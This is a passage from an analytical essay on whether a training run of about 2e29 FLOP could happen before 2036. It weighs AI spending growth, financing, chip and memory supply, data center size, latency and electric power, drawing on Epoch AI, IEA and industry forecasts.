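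At ownership cost, a 2e29 FLOP run costs $180 billion, or about 1.1e18 FLOP per dollar. A laboratory spending $40 billion a year, as Anthropic was in the third quarter of 2026, could put $8 billion into one run and get about 9e27 FLOP. The 2e29 FLOP run is 22 times larger. The table shows when the same laboratory could afford it if FLOP per dollar improves 49% a year.

| Yearly growth in spending | Similar to | Run affordable | Yearly budget by then | Cost of the run by then |
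|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | Anthropic's recent growth | Spring 2028 | $450 billion | $90 billion |
| 3x | OpenAI's recent growth | Autumn 2028 | $390 billion | $80 billion |
| 1.7x | Hyperscaler capex | End of 2029 | $240 billion | $47 billion |
| None | A plateau | Mid-2034 | $40 billion | $8 billion |

The date in every row is before 2036, including the row that assumes no further growth in spending. Paying one and a half times the ownership cost would delay the date in the first row by about three months and the date in the last row by a year. But in the top two rows, one laboratory would have to spend about as much in a year as all the hyperscalers invested in 2025.

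Spending growth matters far more if AGI needs a larger run. A run of 1e31 FLOP, the upper end of the central estimate with 2026 methods, would be possible in 2034 in the 1.7x row and in 2044 if spending plateaus. These dates don't allow for better algorithms.

Growth in spending is easily confused with growth in compute, which also reflects better chips. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and its computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year, because the chips improved. Multiplying that fourfold figure by 1.49 to account for better performance per dollar would count the improvement twice. For the industry as a whole, 70% growth in capex and 49% growth in performance per dollar imply that the compute added each year grows 2.5-fold, which is what Epoch AI finds in chip sales.

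### Whether spending has to slow around 2030

Spending on training runs cannot keep growing at its recent rate for long. If a run costs $8 billion in 2026 and the cost grows 3.5 times each year, the 2028 run will cost about $100 billion and the 2030 run $1.2 trillion. Companies might be able to raise $100 billion based on what AI already earns, but they could raise $1.2 trillion only if AI had become one of the largest industries in the world.

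Once spending stops rising, training compute grows only as fast as chips improve. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year, training compute would double every 1.7 years instead of every five months. Growing fivefold a year for six years multiplies training compute by about 16,000, and repeating that from better chips alone would take 24 years. On this argument, the years up to about 2029 are unusually favorable for AGI, and if it has not arrived by then, the wait could be long. Chip improvement might also slow, since chip designers pay for their research out of sales that would no longer be growing. However, weaker demand would reduce Nvidia's profit margin and give buyers a one-time price cut.

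Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion from the supply side. OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the industry for a while by taking compute from everyone else. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year while the total triples each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total does, so keeping up the fourfold pace would require AI capex to more than double every year. If compute per dollar improves at the newer rate of 49% a year, capex would have to grow 2.7-fold annually, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $19 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically.

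Financial analysts expect capex to follow a much flatter path. The consensus in Vanguard's chart rises to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion through 2030. That would still be enough for the example run, whose equipment would cost $325 billion in mid-2030, a little over a quarter of one year's capex. However, the hyperscalers would have to make that much available to a single developer.

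Even with this plateau, capex from 2026 to 2030 adds up to about $5.4 trillion on the consensus figures. At 22 cents a year for each dollar, the equipment would cost about $1.2 trillion a year by the end of the decade. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. To cover that cost, the market would have to grow sixfold in about four years, or 57% a year. The revenue needed may be lower, because some of the capex serves advertising and ordinary cloud customers, or higher, because revenue also has to cover staff and other costs.

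Recent growth has been far faster than 57%. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Adding Anthropic's third-quarter spending rate to OpenAI's planned spending puts their 2026 compute spending at about $90 billion, which revenue at the August rate would roughly cover.

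You and Bye caution that the jump may reflect a one-time change, when AI coding agents became good enough to rely on in late 2025, and that growth could settle down as it did after ChatGPT's launch. Growth already shows signs of slowing, since combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter but then took about four months to double again. The total is also somewhat inflated, because Anthropic books the full price of sales made through cloud platforms while OpenAI books only its share. If the two companies kept tripling every year, they would be as large as today's world economy in about six years, so growth has to slow at some point unless AI transforms the economy first.

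The 2026 figures therefore weaken the case for a plateau at current budgets, but they are much weaker evidence for fourfold growth through 2030. Growth close to the 1.7x row is more plausible, with a faster rate in the next year or two and a slower one later.

### Borrowing, delays and double-counted orders

Revenue pays for compute over several years, but builders need the money up front. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic handled this gap. In November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, the company announced $50 billion of American infrastructure. Investors have since lent $34.5 billion for Google-designed chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centers, which together nearly equal the amount announced.

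A separate company borrows the money for the chips, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, covers much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt. The largest protected portion pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion is unprotected and repaid after the rest, so it pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth, partly because investors were willing to lend without that protection. The companies behind the deal describe it as the first in a program of more than 20 GW through 2028, which would require roughly $700 billion at the same price per gigawatt.

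The evidence about funding is good for the next year or two and weaker after that. Most of the money was available because a supplier guaranteed it, and suppliers can guarantee only a limited amount. If AI revenue disappointed, Broadcom would lose chip sales just as its guarantees came due.

Elon Musk, who is himself buying compute on a very large scale, wrote on November 21, 2026, that "the cash shortage is also going to be nuts next year," Mint reports. He argued that a delay of even a few months between paying for equipment and getting it to work reliably would mean the industry needs hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital. A rough calculation supports his estimate. Capex of $1.1 trillion in 2027 is about $90 billion a month, so a three-month delay ties up some $275 billion that earns nothing.

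Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that several chipmakers are each expanding on the assumption that OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others will buy huge volumes from them. The combined orders may fall short of what the chipmakers are preparing to supply. Fakti, which reported his remarks, adds that companies Nvidia has invested in could provide about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue next year. Altman also said that supply still lags behind demand, so the danger is a later glut. A glut would help AGI developers that still have money by making chips cheaper, but lenders who had lost money on the last round of data centers would be slow to finance the next.

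Some investors are already nervous. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter, and its shares had fallen by a third since January.

### How earlier forecasts of spending and prices did

The best-documented test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predicted how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. They also predicted the lowest price, by the same dates, of a fixed amount of computing speed on a widely used processor. Using these forecasts in Cotra's model lowered its probability of transformative AI by 2070 to 35%.

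Hadshar compared the forecasts for 2024 with Epoch AI's estimates from 2023 and found several already inaccurate, even though they were made two years after Cotra's and for an earlier date. The forecasts were of records, either the largest sum spent or the lowest price reached. Such a forecast can be proved wrong before its deadline only if the record has already gone beyond it, so the forecasters must have underestimated the spending or overestimated the lowest price. The forecasts for 2030 and 2050 are still unresolved.

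Cotra called her hardware price forecasts the numbers in her report most likely to be "knowably mistaken," because she had neither read the industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed hardware experts. Her guess about spending in 2020 has held up better. She thought the most expensive unreleased training run that year cost between $2 million and $8 million. If that cost grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach $4 billion to $15 billion in 2026, a range that includes the $8 billion run assumed above.

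Professional analysts have made the same kind of error over much shorter periods. Wall Street's consensus for 2026 capex rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). This is a reason to doubt the flat forecast after 2027, which comes from the same kind of consensus, but only a limited one, because all of these misses date from a boom. Cautious forecasts were bound to look bad then, and the misses don't show whether forecasters can predict a downturn.

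## How many chips can be made and joined into one training run

The 2e29 FLOP run needs about 32 million H100-equivalents in 16-bit arithmetic, or 16 million in 8-bit. Around the end of 2025, the world had just over 15 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The run therefore depends mostly on chips nobody had made by then, and on whether so many chips can work together on one model.

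### How an AI chip is made

Companies such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. As Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains, TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC then cuts the wafers into logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic.

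A logic die needs a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nearly all HBM is made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC places the memory and the logic side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a form of advanced packaging it calls CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that logic production takes place about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaging about 8 weeks before. The finished chips still have to go into servers, and the servers into a data center with networking, power and cooling.

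Output can grow only as fast as the scarcest of these inputs. In 2025, the four American designers used more than 90% of the world's packaging capacity and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They could get more logic by outbidding phone and PC makers, but getting more packaging or memory required new production lines.

Packaging was the tightest stage in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then raised its packaging capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and memory became the main limit. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026), Epoch AI described all three memory makers as effectively sold out and expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Newer chips also need more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, compared with 141 GB for the H200.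 Memory rose from 52% to 63% of the four designers' component spending between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The shortage has slowed growth but hasn't stopped it. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped TPUs with the computing power of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. One supplier's shipments are limited evidence of overall growth, since the memory used in those chips may have left less for other buyers.

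The supply of logic chips is likely to be the next problem, because Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to TSMC's 3-nanometer process, where AI chips will take a larger share of capacity.

### The 2024 feasibility study

The figure of 2e29 FLOP comes from an Epoch AI study of whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. Epoch considered four constraints: power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (unavoidable delays in the calculation itself). For each, it projected what would be available in 2030, estimated how much one developer could use, and calculated the largest run that would fit into two to nine months. Most inputs were uncertain, so it ran the calculation many times with values drawn from ranges.

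The study assumed that chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year and that each new chip would be 44% faster than the previous year's. It gave the best-supplied developer about a third of the world's stock and assumed that 80% of this would be available for training, so one run could use about 26% of all AI chips. The median projection was 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9e29 FLOP, with a range of 20 million to 400 million, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. If TSMC devoted all its most advanced production to AI chips, the limit would rise to between 1e30 and 2e31 FLOP.

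Epoch AI estimated that latency would cap a run at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP, power at 2e28 to 2e30, and data at 6e28 to 2e32. It concluded that a run of about 2e29 FLOP was likely to be feasible by 2030, with power the first limit and chips the second. Such a run might still prove infeasible, because the ranges for power, chips and data all start below 2e29.

### New capacity and total stock

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, it had grown about sixfold, as buyers rushed to get the new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

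The 2024 study's assumptions have held up well. Multiplying its growth in production by its gain in chip speed gives 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year, and the measured rate is in the upper half of that range. If chips got 44% faster each year, the number sold must have grown about 1.7-fold annually.

The drop from 6 to 2.5 does not establish a steady decline. Epoch AI found some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it was not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin, for which Nvidia had recorded no sales by the end of July. Epoch AI's older figure of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 includes the 2023 surge, so it is too high to project from.

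These rates describe new capacity, but a training run draws on the total stock, including chips from earlier years. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while the capacity added that year was 2.7 times what was added in 2024. If the stock ended 2025 at 15 million H100-equivalents, it started the year at about 5 million, and 10 million were new. If additions grew 2.5-fold in 2026, they would reach 25 million and bring the stock to 40 million. Even if additions then stayed at 25 million a year, the stock would reach 140 million by the end of 2030.

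The share of the stock that one run can use matters just as much. The study's figure of 26% looks high today. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a leading laboratory had perhaps 10%. If it put 40% of its chips into one run, as in the budget projection above, the run would use 4% of the world's stock. The table shows when 32 million H100-equivalents would be available to one run at each share.

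| New capacity after 2026 | World stock at end of 2030 (H100-equivalents) | One run gets 26% | One run gets 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5x a year | 1.6 billion | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
| Grows 1.5x a year | 345 million | Late 2028 | Late 2032 |
| Stays at 25 million a year | 140 million | Spring 2030 | Not by 2036 |

Training in 8-bit would halve the requirement and bring the top right-hand date forward to mid-2029. The dates could also be later than shown, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips when they are delivered, which can be some time before they are running, and does not subtract retired ones. Retirements matter little while the stock is growing quickly. But in the bottom row, if chips were retired after five years, the stock would level off at 125 million, only just enough for the run even at a 26% share.

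The top row also requires a large supply of logic chips. The 2024 study projected that leading-edge wafer production would grow 5% to 20% a year, or 27% if TSMC invested much more. AI chips used about 12% of these wafers in 2025. If the number of AI chips keeps growing 1.7-fold a year and each takes up the same share of a wafer, they will need the world's entire supply between 2029 and 2031, or in about 2032 if wafer production grows 27% a year. Growth of 2.5-fold a year therefore cannot last much beyond 2030 without a wave of new chip factories (fabs), which take years to build.

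### Longer lead times

Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that lead times lengthen as projects get larger, and argue that these delays will slow the growth of compute well before the money runs out.

| What the laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
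| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. Edelman and Ho think investors will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and then decide about the next one, rather than risk a thousandfold expansion all at once. Longer lead times therefore mean longer waits between decisions. In mid-2025, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035.

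The argument holds only if investors wait. A company that starts a new data center every year will open one every year, whether each takes one year or three to build. So far, investors have not waited much. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is nearly four times the roughly $13 billion a year that Edelman and Ho cite for mid-2025, and Anthropic's infrastructure plan of November 2025 was for more than five times its annual revenue at the time.

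Some projects are also moving faster than the table suggests. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's 2026 data project that it will reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Edelman and Ho say the added delay could be as short as four months per tenfold increase. They also expect growth in training compute to slow later than growth in total compute, because a laboratory can keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two by shifting chips from other work.

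The argument is stronger for fabs, because their owners have to commit years in advance, before they know whether demand will last. A fab approved in early 2027 would open in 2031 or 2032, so if chipmakers wait to see how one round of fabs pays off before approving the next, there is time for only about two rounds before 2036.

### Whether chips can keep improving

Growth in new capacity also depends on faster chips. In December 2025, Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for methods of running language models at low precision, argued that chip improvement is nearly exhausted. He thinks recent gains came largely from features that designers can introduce only once, such as lower-precision arithmetic, and that few of these are left. Dan Fu, who works on software that makes AI chips run faster, replied that developers still have plenty of room for gains because they leave much of their existing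 hardware's speed unused.

Dettmers has a good case on precision. According to Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, or roughly 110-fold over ten years. Common number formats shrank from 32 bits to 8 or 4 over a similar period. Each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed, so lower precision accounts for a factor of four to eight of that growth. Without it, performance would have grown about 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below the formats now in use, so future growth may be closer to that rate.

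The other sources of improvement, however, were still producing gains in 2025. Epoch AI's data on performance per dollar, adjusted for precision, put Nvidia's GB200 at 1.8 times the H100 and the later GB300 at 2.3 times. H100 sales began in late 2022, so this is an improvement of about 30% a year. One generation is too little evidence to tell how long that will continue, and Rubin will be the next test.

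The example run gives a rough estimate of Fu's headroom. At 60% utilization instead of 40%, the run would need a third fewer chips. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would halve the number, and moving to 4-bit would halve it again, if models can be trained at that precision without losing quality. Together, the three changes would cut the requirement from 32 million H100-equivalents to about 5 million.

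Developers can make this sixfold gain only once, and it equals about 13 months of growth at the recent fivefold annual rate. They have already used some of it, since Epoch AI understands that major laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats for training. If Dettmers is right and chips stop improving altogether, new capacity could still grow about 1.7-fold a year through larger numbers of chips. That is slightly faster than the rate in the middle row of the stock table, so the run would remain possible before 2036.

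### The latency wall

Adding chips to a training run speeds it up only to a point. Training proceeds in steps. In each one, the chips process a batch of tokens in parallel, combine their results and adjust the model's parameters before starting the next. Within a step, the tokens pass through the model's layers in order. Even with unlimited chips, a run cannot be shorter than

(tokens ÷ batch size) × number of layers × delay per layer

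Epoch AI's 2024 study used existing hardware to estimate the delay per layer. Training involves eight matrix multiplications per layer, one after another. On an Nvidia A100, each takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and sharing the result among the eight chips in a server takes another 9.2. The total is about 110 microseconds per layer, rising to about 400 when each multiplication must be split across many servers.

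Larger batches reduce the number of training steps, but the benefit fades beyond the critical batch size. Past that size, extra tokens barely improve each adjustment to the model, so the run uses more computation without finishing much sooner. Nobody knows the critical batch size for very large models. The study started from 60 million tokens, the batch size GPT-4 is rumored to have reached.

The example run's 830 trillion tokens would take about 14 million steps at that batch size. The study's assumptions imply roughly 325 layers for a model with 40 trillion parameters. The run would then take at least about six days if delays were close to those inside a single server, or three weeks if they were 400 microseconds per layer. Both are far below the planned 180 days, so latency does not prevent a run of this size.

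It becomes a problem for larger runs, because bigger models have more layers and need more data. The study's ceiling of 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP overlaps with the earlier estimate of what AGI would require, which centered on 1e30 to 1e31 FLOP with 2026 methods. Larger groups of directly connected chips, better communication software, or models with fewer layers would each raise the ceiling. The ceiling already assumes that batches can grow with the model, which Epoch AI calls speculative.

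### One site or several

The simplest way to connect the chips is to put them in one place. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Colossus 2, with about 1.5 million, as the largest in November 2026. If this trend continued, one site would hold 32 million by mid-2029.

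Hyperion's projected 3.7 million in January 2028 is the largest figure in Epoch AI's data, but the trend implies more than 5 million by then. Companies may still announce bigger sites, but they have little time left to build them by that date.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems, projects that the leading system in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. To supply the example run, each of those chips would have to match 16 H100s. The TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about 2.5 H100s each. Chips would therefore have to improve about 1.6-fold a year, the rate of the past decade. If gains from lower-precision arithmetic are ending, two million chips probably won't be enough.

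The alternative is to divide each batch among several sites and combine the results over fiber-optic links. Google reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model across multiple data centers. Distance is a minor obstacle. Epoch AI calculated that, at the speed signals travel through fiber, each synchronization around an 11,000-kilometer loop connecting major American data centers would take at least 0.11 seconds.

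The amount of data is a bigger problem. After every step, the sites must exchange an adjustment for each of the model's 40 trillion parameters. Each exchange would take about 12.5 seconds through a single high-end 2024 network switch, and 14 million exchanges would take more than five years. Epoch AI expected links of 4 to 20 petabits per second by 2030, using many switches and fibers in parallel. These would cut each exchange to between 0.03 and 0.16 seconds.

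Synchronization, including the delay from distance, would then add 23 to 43 days to the 180-day run, or less if the chips kept calculating while the data moved. By that estimate, nine sites the size of Hyperion could do the work of one much larger site. But one developer would need to control all nine at once, and no laboratory has publicly reported a run close to that scale.

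## Electric power and the energy efficiency of chips

At the efficiency of the New Carlisle data center in mid-2026, the 2e29 FLOP run needs about 51 GW. Over 180 days that comes to roughly 220 TWh of electricity, nearly half of what all the world's data centers used in 2025. No developer could get that much power, so the run depends on more efficient chips. The calculation is

power = training compute ÷ (run time in seconds × FLOP per joule)

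A watt is one joule a second, so a chip's FLOP per joule equals its FLOP/s per watt. After accounting for cooling, networking and idle time, the whole site delivers about 2.5e11 useful FLOP per joule as of mid-2026.

### From 51 GW to about 10

In a white paper written with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has risen 40% a year. For a broader set of chips used in machine learning, it rose 26% a year. The table applies four years of improvement at each rate to the example run. It also shows the effects of 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the power, and of a nine-month run.

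| The run in mid-2030 | Efficiency up 40% a year | Efficiency up 26% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 180 days | 13 GW | 20 GW |
| 8-bit, 180 days | 6.6 GW | 10 GW |
| 8-bit, nine months | 4.4 GW | 6.7 GW |

All but one of these figures fall within the 4–16 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI project for the largest runs in 2030. They instead extrapolated from the runs of 2025, the largest of which drew over 100 MW. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, but power grows more slowly because chips become more efficient and runs get longer. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and run length 1.15-fold, power grows about 2.8-fold, which is within their range of 2.2 to 2.9. They did not model in detail whether anyone could supply the electricity.

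The starting point of 51 GW is probably too high, because New Carlisle's chips are barely more efficient than the H100. Colossus 2 uses roughly a gigawatt for 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 0.7 kW each. At that rate, the run would need about 21 GW today and under 6 GW in 2030, even in 16-bit.

Growth in the largest sites provides a rough check on the 40% figure. According to Epoch AI, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Together, these rates imply that efficiency has improved about 43% a year, but they cover only two years, during which the industry changed chip generations. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the efficiency of leading AI chips has improved 30–40% a year over the past decade and thinks the gains are gradually slowing.

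### Where one run could get its power

Epoch AI's 2024 feasibility study found that a single data center campus of 2 to 5 GW was feasible by 2030. At least 27 American power plants had more than 2.5 GW of capacity, the largest being the 6.8 GW Grand Coulee dam, but long-term contracts probably committed much of their output. The most recent plants above 3 GW had taken about five years to build. Epoch AI therefore thought a campus above 3 GW would have to draw on the grid. It considered a campus above 10 GW unlikely because it expected all of Northern Virginia, the country's largest data center hub, to have about 10 GW by then.

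If the record for power at one site keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass 6 GW in 2029 and 13 GW in about 2030. That is faster than the study expected, and a few more doublings would require more power at one site than any power station in the United States can supply. Spreading the run over several sites avoids this problem but requires the networking described in the previous section.

For a training run spread across the country, the study assumed that American data center capacity would grow 15% a year, from about 40 GW in 2024 to 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The study put one run's share at 26% of that, so a run could draw about 8 GW. Allowing for uncertainty, the range was 2 to 45 GW.

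According to the American Public Power Association, Goldman Sachs now expects American data center capacity to reach about 95 GW by the end of 2027, three years before the study's central case reaches 90 GW. That forecast depends on developers finishing projects on schedule. They added 8.5 GW in 2025 and have scheduled 13.6 GW for 2026 and 36.3 GW for 2027. If only half of the 2027 additions arrive on time, the total will be about 77 GW, still well ahead of the study's path.

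### Power for all AI

A single run is only a small part of the demand for electricity. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) projects that all data centers together will use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. AI-focused data centers account for about 465 TWh of the 2030 figure, more than three times their 2025 consumption. 465 TWh a year is an average of 53 GW. A 13 GW run would use about a quarter of that power while it lasted, and a 6.6 GW run about an eighth.

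Data centers' average consumption is lower than their capacity because they rarely draw all the power they are built for. Goldman Sachs assumes they use 70% of it. At that rate, the IEA's 53 GW of average AI demand would require about 75 GW of capacity. Epoch AI and EPRI consider more than 100 GW of capacity worldwide plausible by 2030, with more than 50 GW of it in the United States.

Current power demand from American data centers is uncertain. Goldman Sachs puts it at 31 GW in 2025, while S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) gives 64.4 GW. S&P Global's figure includes cryptocurrency mining and may be closer to capacity than to average use. Comparing one forecaster's demand with another's supply can therefore show a false shortage or hide a real one.

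The IEA's central case may be too low. It assumes annual shipments of AI chips will grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, or 17% a year. At the recent pace of about 70% a year, shipments would pass the IEA's 2030 level in 2027. The IEA expects the risk of underestimating demand to grow after 2030, once factories and grids have caught up.

Electricity demand cannot follow the chip trend for long, though. In the previous section's fastest projection, the world has 1.6 billion H100-equivalents at the end of 2030. If new chips need between 0.7 and 1.6 kW per H100-equivalent in 2026 and efficiency then improves 40% a year, that stock would need roughly 400 to 900 GW. The United States generated 477 GW on average in 2023. Under the same assumptions, the middle projection of 345 million H100-equivalents would need about 120 to 250 GW, and the slowest, 140 million, about 70 to 140 GW.

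Power therefore probably rules out the fastest projection and puts the middle one in doubt. If the world has 140 to 345 million AI chips, the example run would use 9% to 23% of them in 16-bit, or about half that share in 8-bit. A laboratory that could devote only 4% of the world's chips to the run could not complete it by 2030.

### Queues, turbines and on-site gas

Even when electricity is affordable, it can arrive too late. A developer can build a data center in one to two years, but the IEA finds that a grid connection takes five to ten years in many places. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, and gas turbines take about five. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that new transmission lines take about ten years.

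Grid connection queues exaggerate demand. By December 2024, large customers in Texas had asked the grid operator, ERCOT, for 63 GW of connections, about three quarters of it for data centers. By January 2026, requests exceeded 230 GW, while the state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Developers will never build many of these projects, but they are in the same queue as the serious ones. ERCOT's own forecasts have risen almost as sharply. According to Data Center Frontier's *The Gigawatt Bottleneck*, ERCOT raised its projection of data center demand in 2030 from 29 GW to 77 GW in one planning cycle.

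Many developers want to avoid the queue for grid connections by generating their own electricity from gas. Companies have announced or started more than 100 GW of such plants worldwide, mostly in the United States. Satellite images of 50 GW of these projects showed that three quarters had not even begun site preparation by February 2026, down from nearly 90% a year earlier.

Replacing the grid with on-site gas turbines also requires more capacity than the data center uses. A gas turbine is available 85% to 95% of the time, while data centers aim for at least 99.999%, so an owner needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines to supply 1 GW reliably. A 13 GW training run would need 17 to 23 GW, about a third of what the leading manufacturers can make in a year, and they already have several years of orders to fill. At the IEA's prices of $1,450 to $2,500 per kilowatt, the turbines would cost $25 billion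 to $57 billion, compared with about $325 billion for the computing equipment in 2030. A developer that could buy the chips could therefore also pay for the turbines, but manufacturers might not be able to deliver them.

Training also strains generators because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. In one case the IEA describes, the power draw of a block of AI training hardware rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A typical on-site turbine can change its output by only about half its capacity in a minute, so operators add batteries to cover the difference.

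The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity by 2030, enough to meet 9 to 20 GW of data center demand after allowing for spare turbines. This would cover 6% to 13% of the growth in American data center capacity. S&P Global (2026) expects on-site generation, mostly gas, to supply about a quarter of new data center demand. The IEA's lower figure seems safer because few projects had broken ground by early 2026.

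### Whether power stops growth before 2030

The research firm Gartner has one of the gloomier forecasts. It warns that grid supply will fall short of demand once data centers use more than 1,200 TWh, which it expects by 2030 (Tom's Hardware, *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*). The shortage would affect all data centers, not just those used for AI. S&P Global says the US could face a power deficit as early as 2028 if data center growth is unrestrained, and sooner in Texas and in PJM, the grid region that includes Northern Virginia.

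Local opposition adds to the delays. Tom's Hardware reports that opponents concerned about power and water costs blocked more than 75 data center projects, worth $130 billion, in the first months of 2026.

Bengio and colleagues are more optimistic in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They think the American build-out is probably enough for training runs of about 10 GW, so energy is unlikely to stop compute from growing before the end of the decade. Their estimate of what the largest runs will need is the same 4–16 GW, so this is not fully independent support for Epoch AI's view. They also cite a Forecasting Research Institute survey with a median forecast that AI will use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030. That share of 2023 generation is about 35 GW on average, which is consistent with Epoch AI and EPRI's 50 GW of American capacity at 70% use.

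The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a shortage at Gartner's 1,200 TWh could leave many projects without power while still allowing one very large run. That total is two and a half times what data centers used in 2025 and a quarter more than the IEA expects them to use in 2030. The example run in 16-bit would use about 57 TWh in 2030, or about 5% of Gartner's total. A leading developer can outbid other users for power or divert its own from other work.

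The optimistic view is therefore more convincing for the largest training run, and the pessimistic view for AI as a whole. The optimistic view would be wrong about the largest run if chip efficiency improved only 26% a year and developers had to train in 16-bit, because the run would then need 20 GW, twice what Bengio and colleagues think the build-out can support. It could also be wrong if enough power was available in total but was spread over dozens of small sites.

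Larger runs would be much harder to supply with power. A run of 1e31 FLOP, the upper end of the central estimate of what AGI needs with 2026 methods, takes 50 times as much computation. With 8-bit arithmetic and nine months of training, it would need about 40 GW in mid-2035 if efficiency rose 40% a year from New Carlisle's level, or 106 GW if it rose 26% a year. Starting from Colossus 2's efficiency would lower these figures to about 17 and 45 GW.

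Such a supply is possible in principle, since the United States added a net 250 GW of gas generation between 2000 and 2010. But turbines take five years and transmission lines take ten, so someone would have to commit to it by about 2030, probably before knowing whether a training run of that size was worthwhile.

### How efficient transistors can become

All these projections assume that chips keep improving. Computers' energy efficiency doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and has doubled about every 2.7 years since, a gain of 29% a year. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient processors can become with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors.

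They divided the energy of one operation into two parts, one for switching transistors and one for charging the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The range chosen for each quantity runs from what looks physically possible to what looks easily achievable. A 4-bit operation, for example, might need anywhere from 30 to 3,000 transistor switches. Voltage has an especially large effect because the formula squares it. Lowering it from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut the energy lost in the wires 49-fold, but at such low voltages a transistor's on and off states are hard to tell apart.

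Ho and colleagues drew values at random from these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7e15 4-bit FLOP per joule for the ceiling. They assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the 16-bit ceiling is 2.9e14 FLOP per joule, 207 times the H100's 1.4e12. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so efficiency could improve roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

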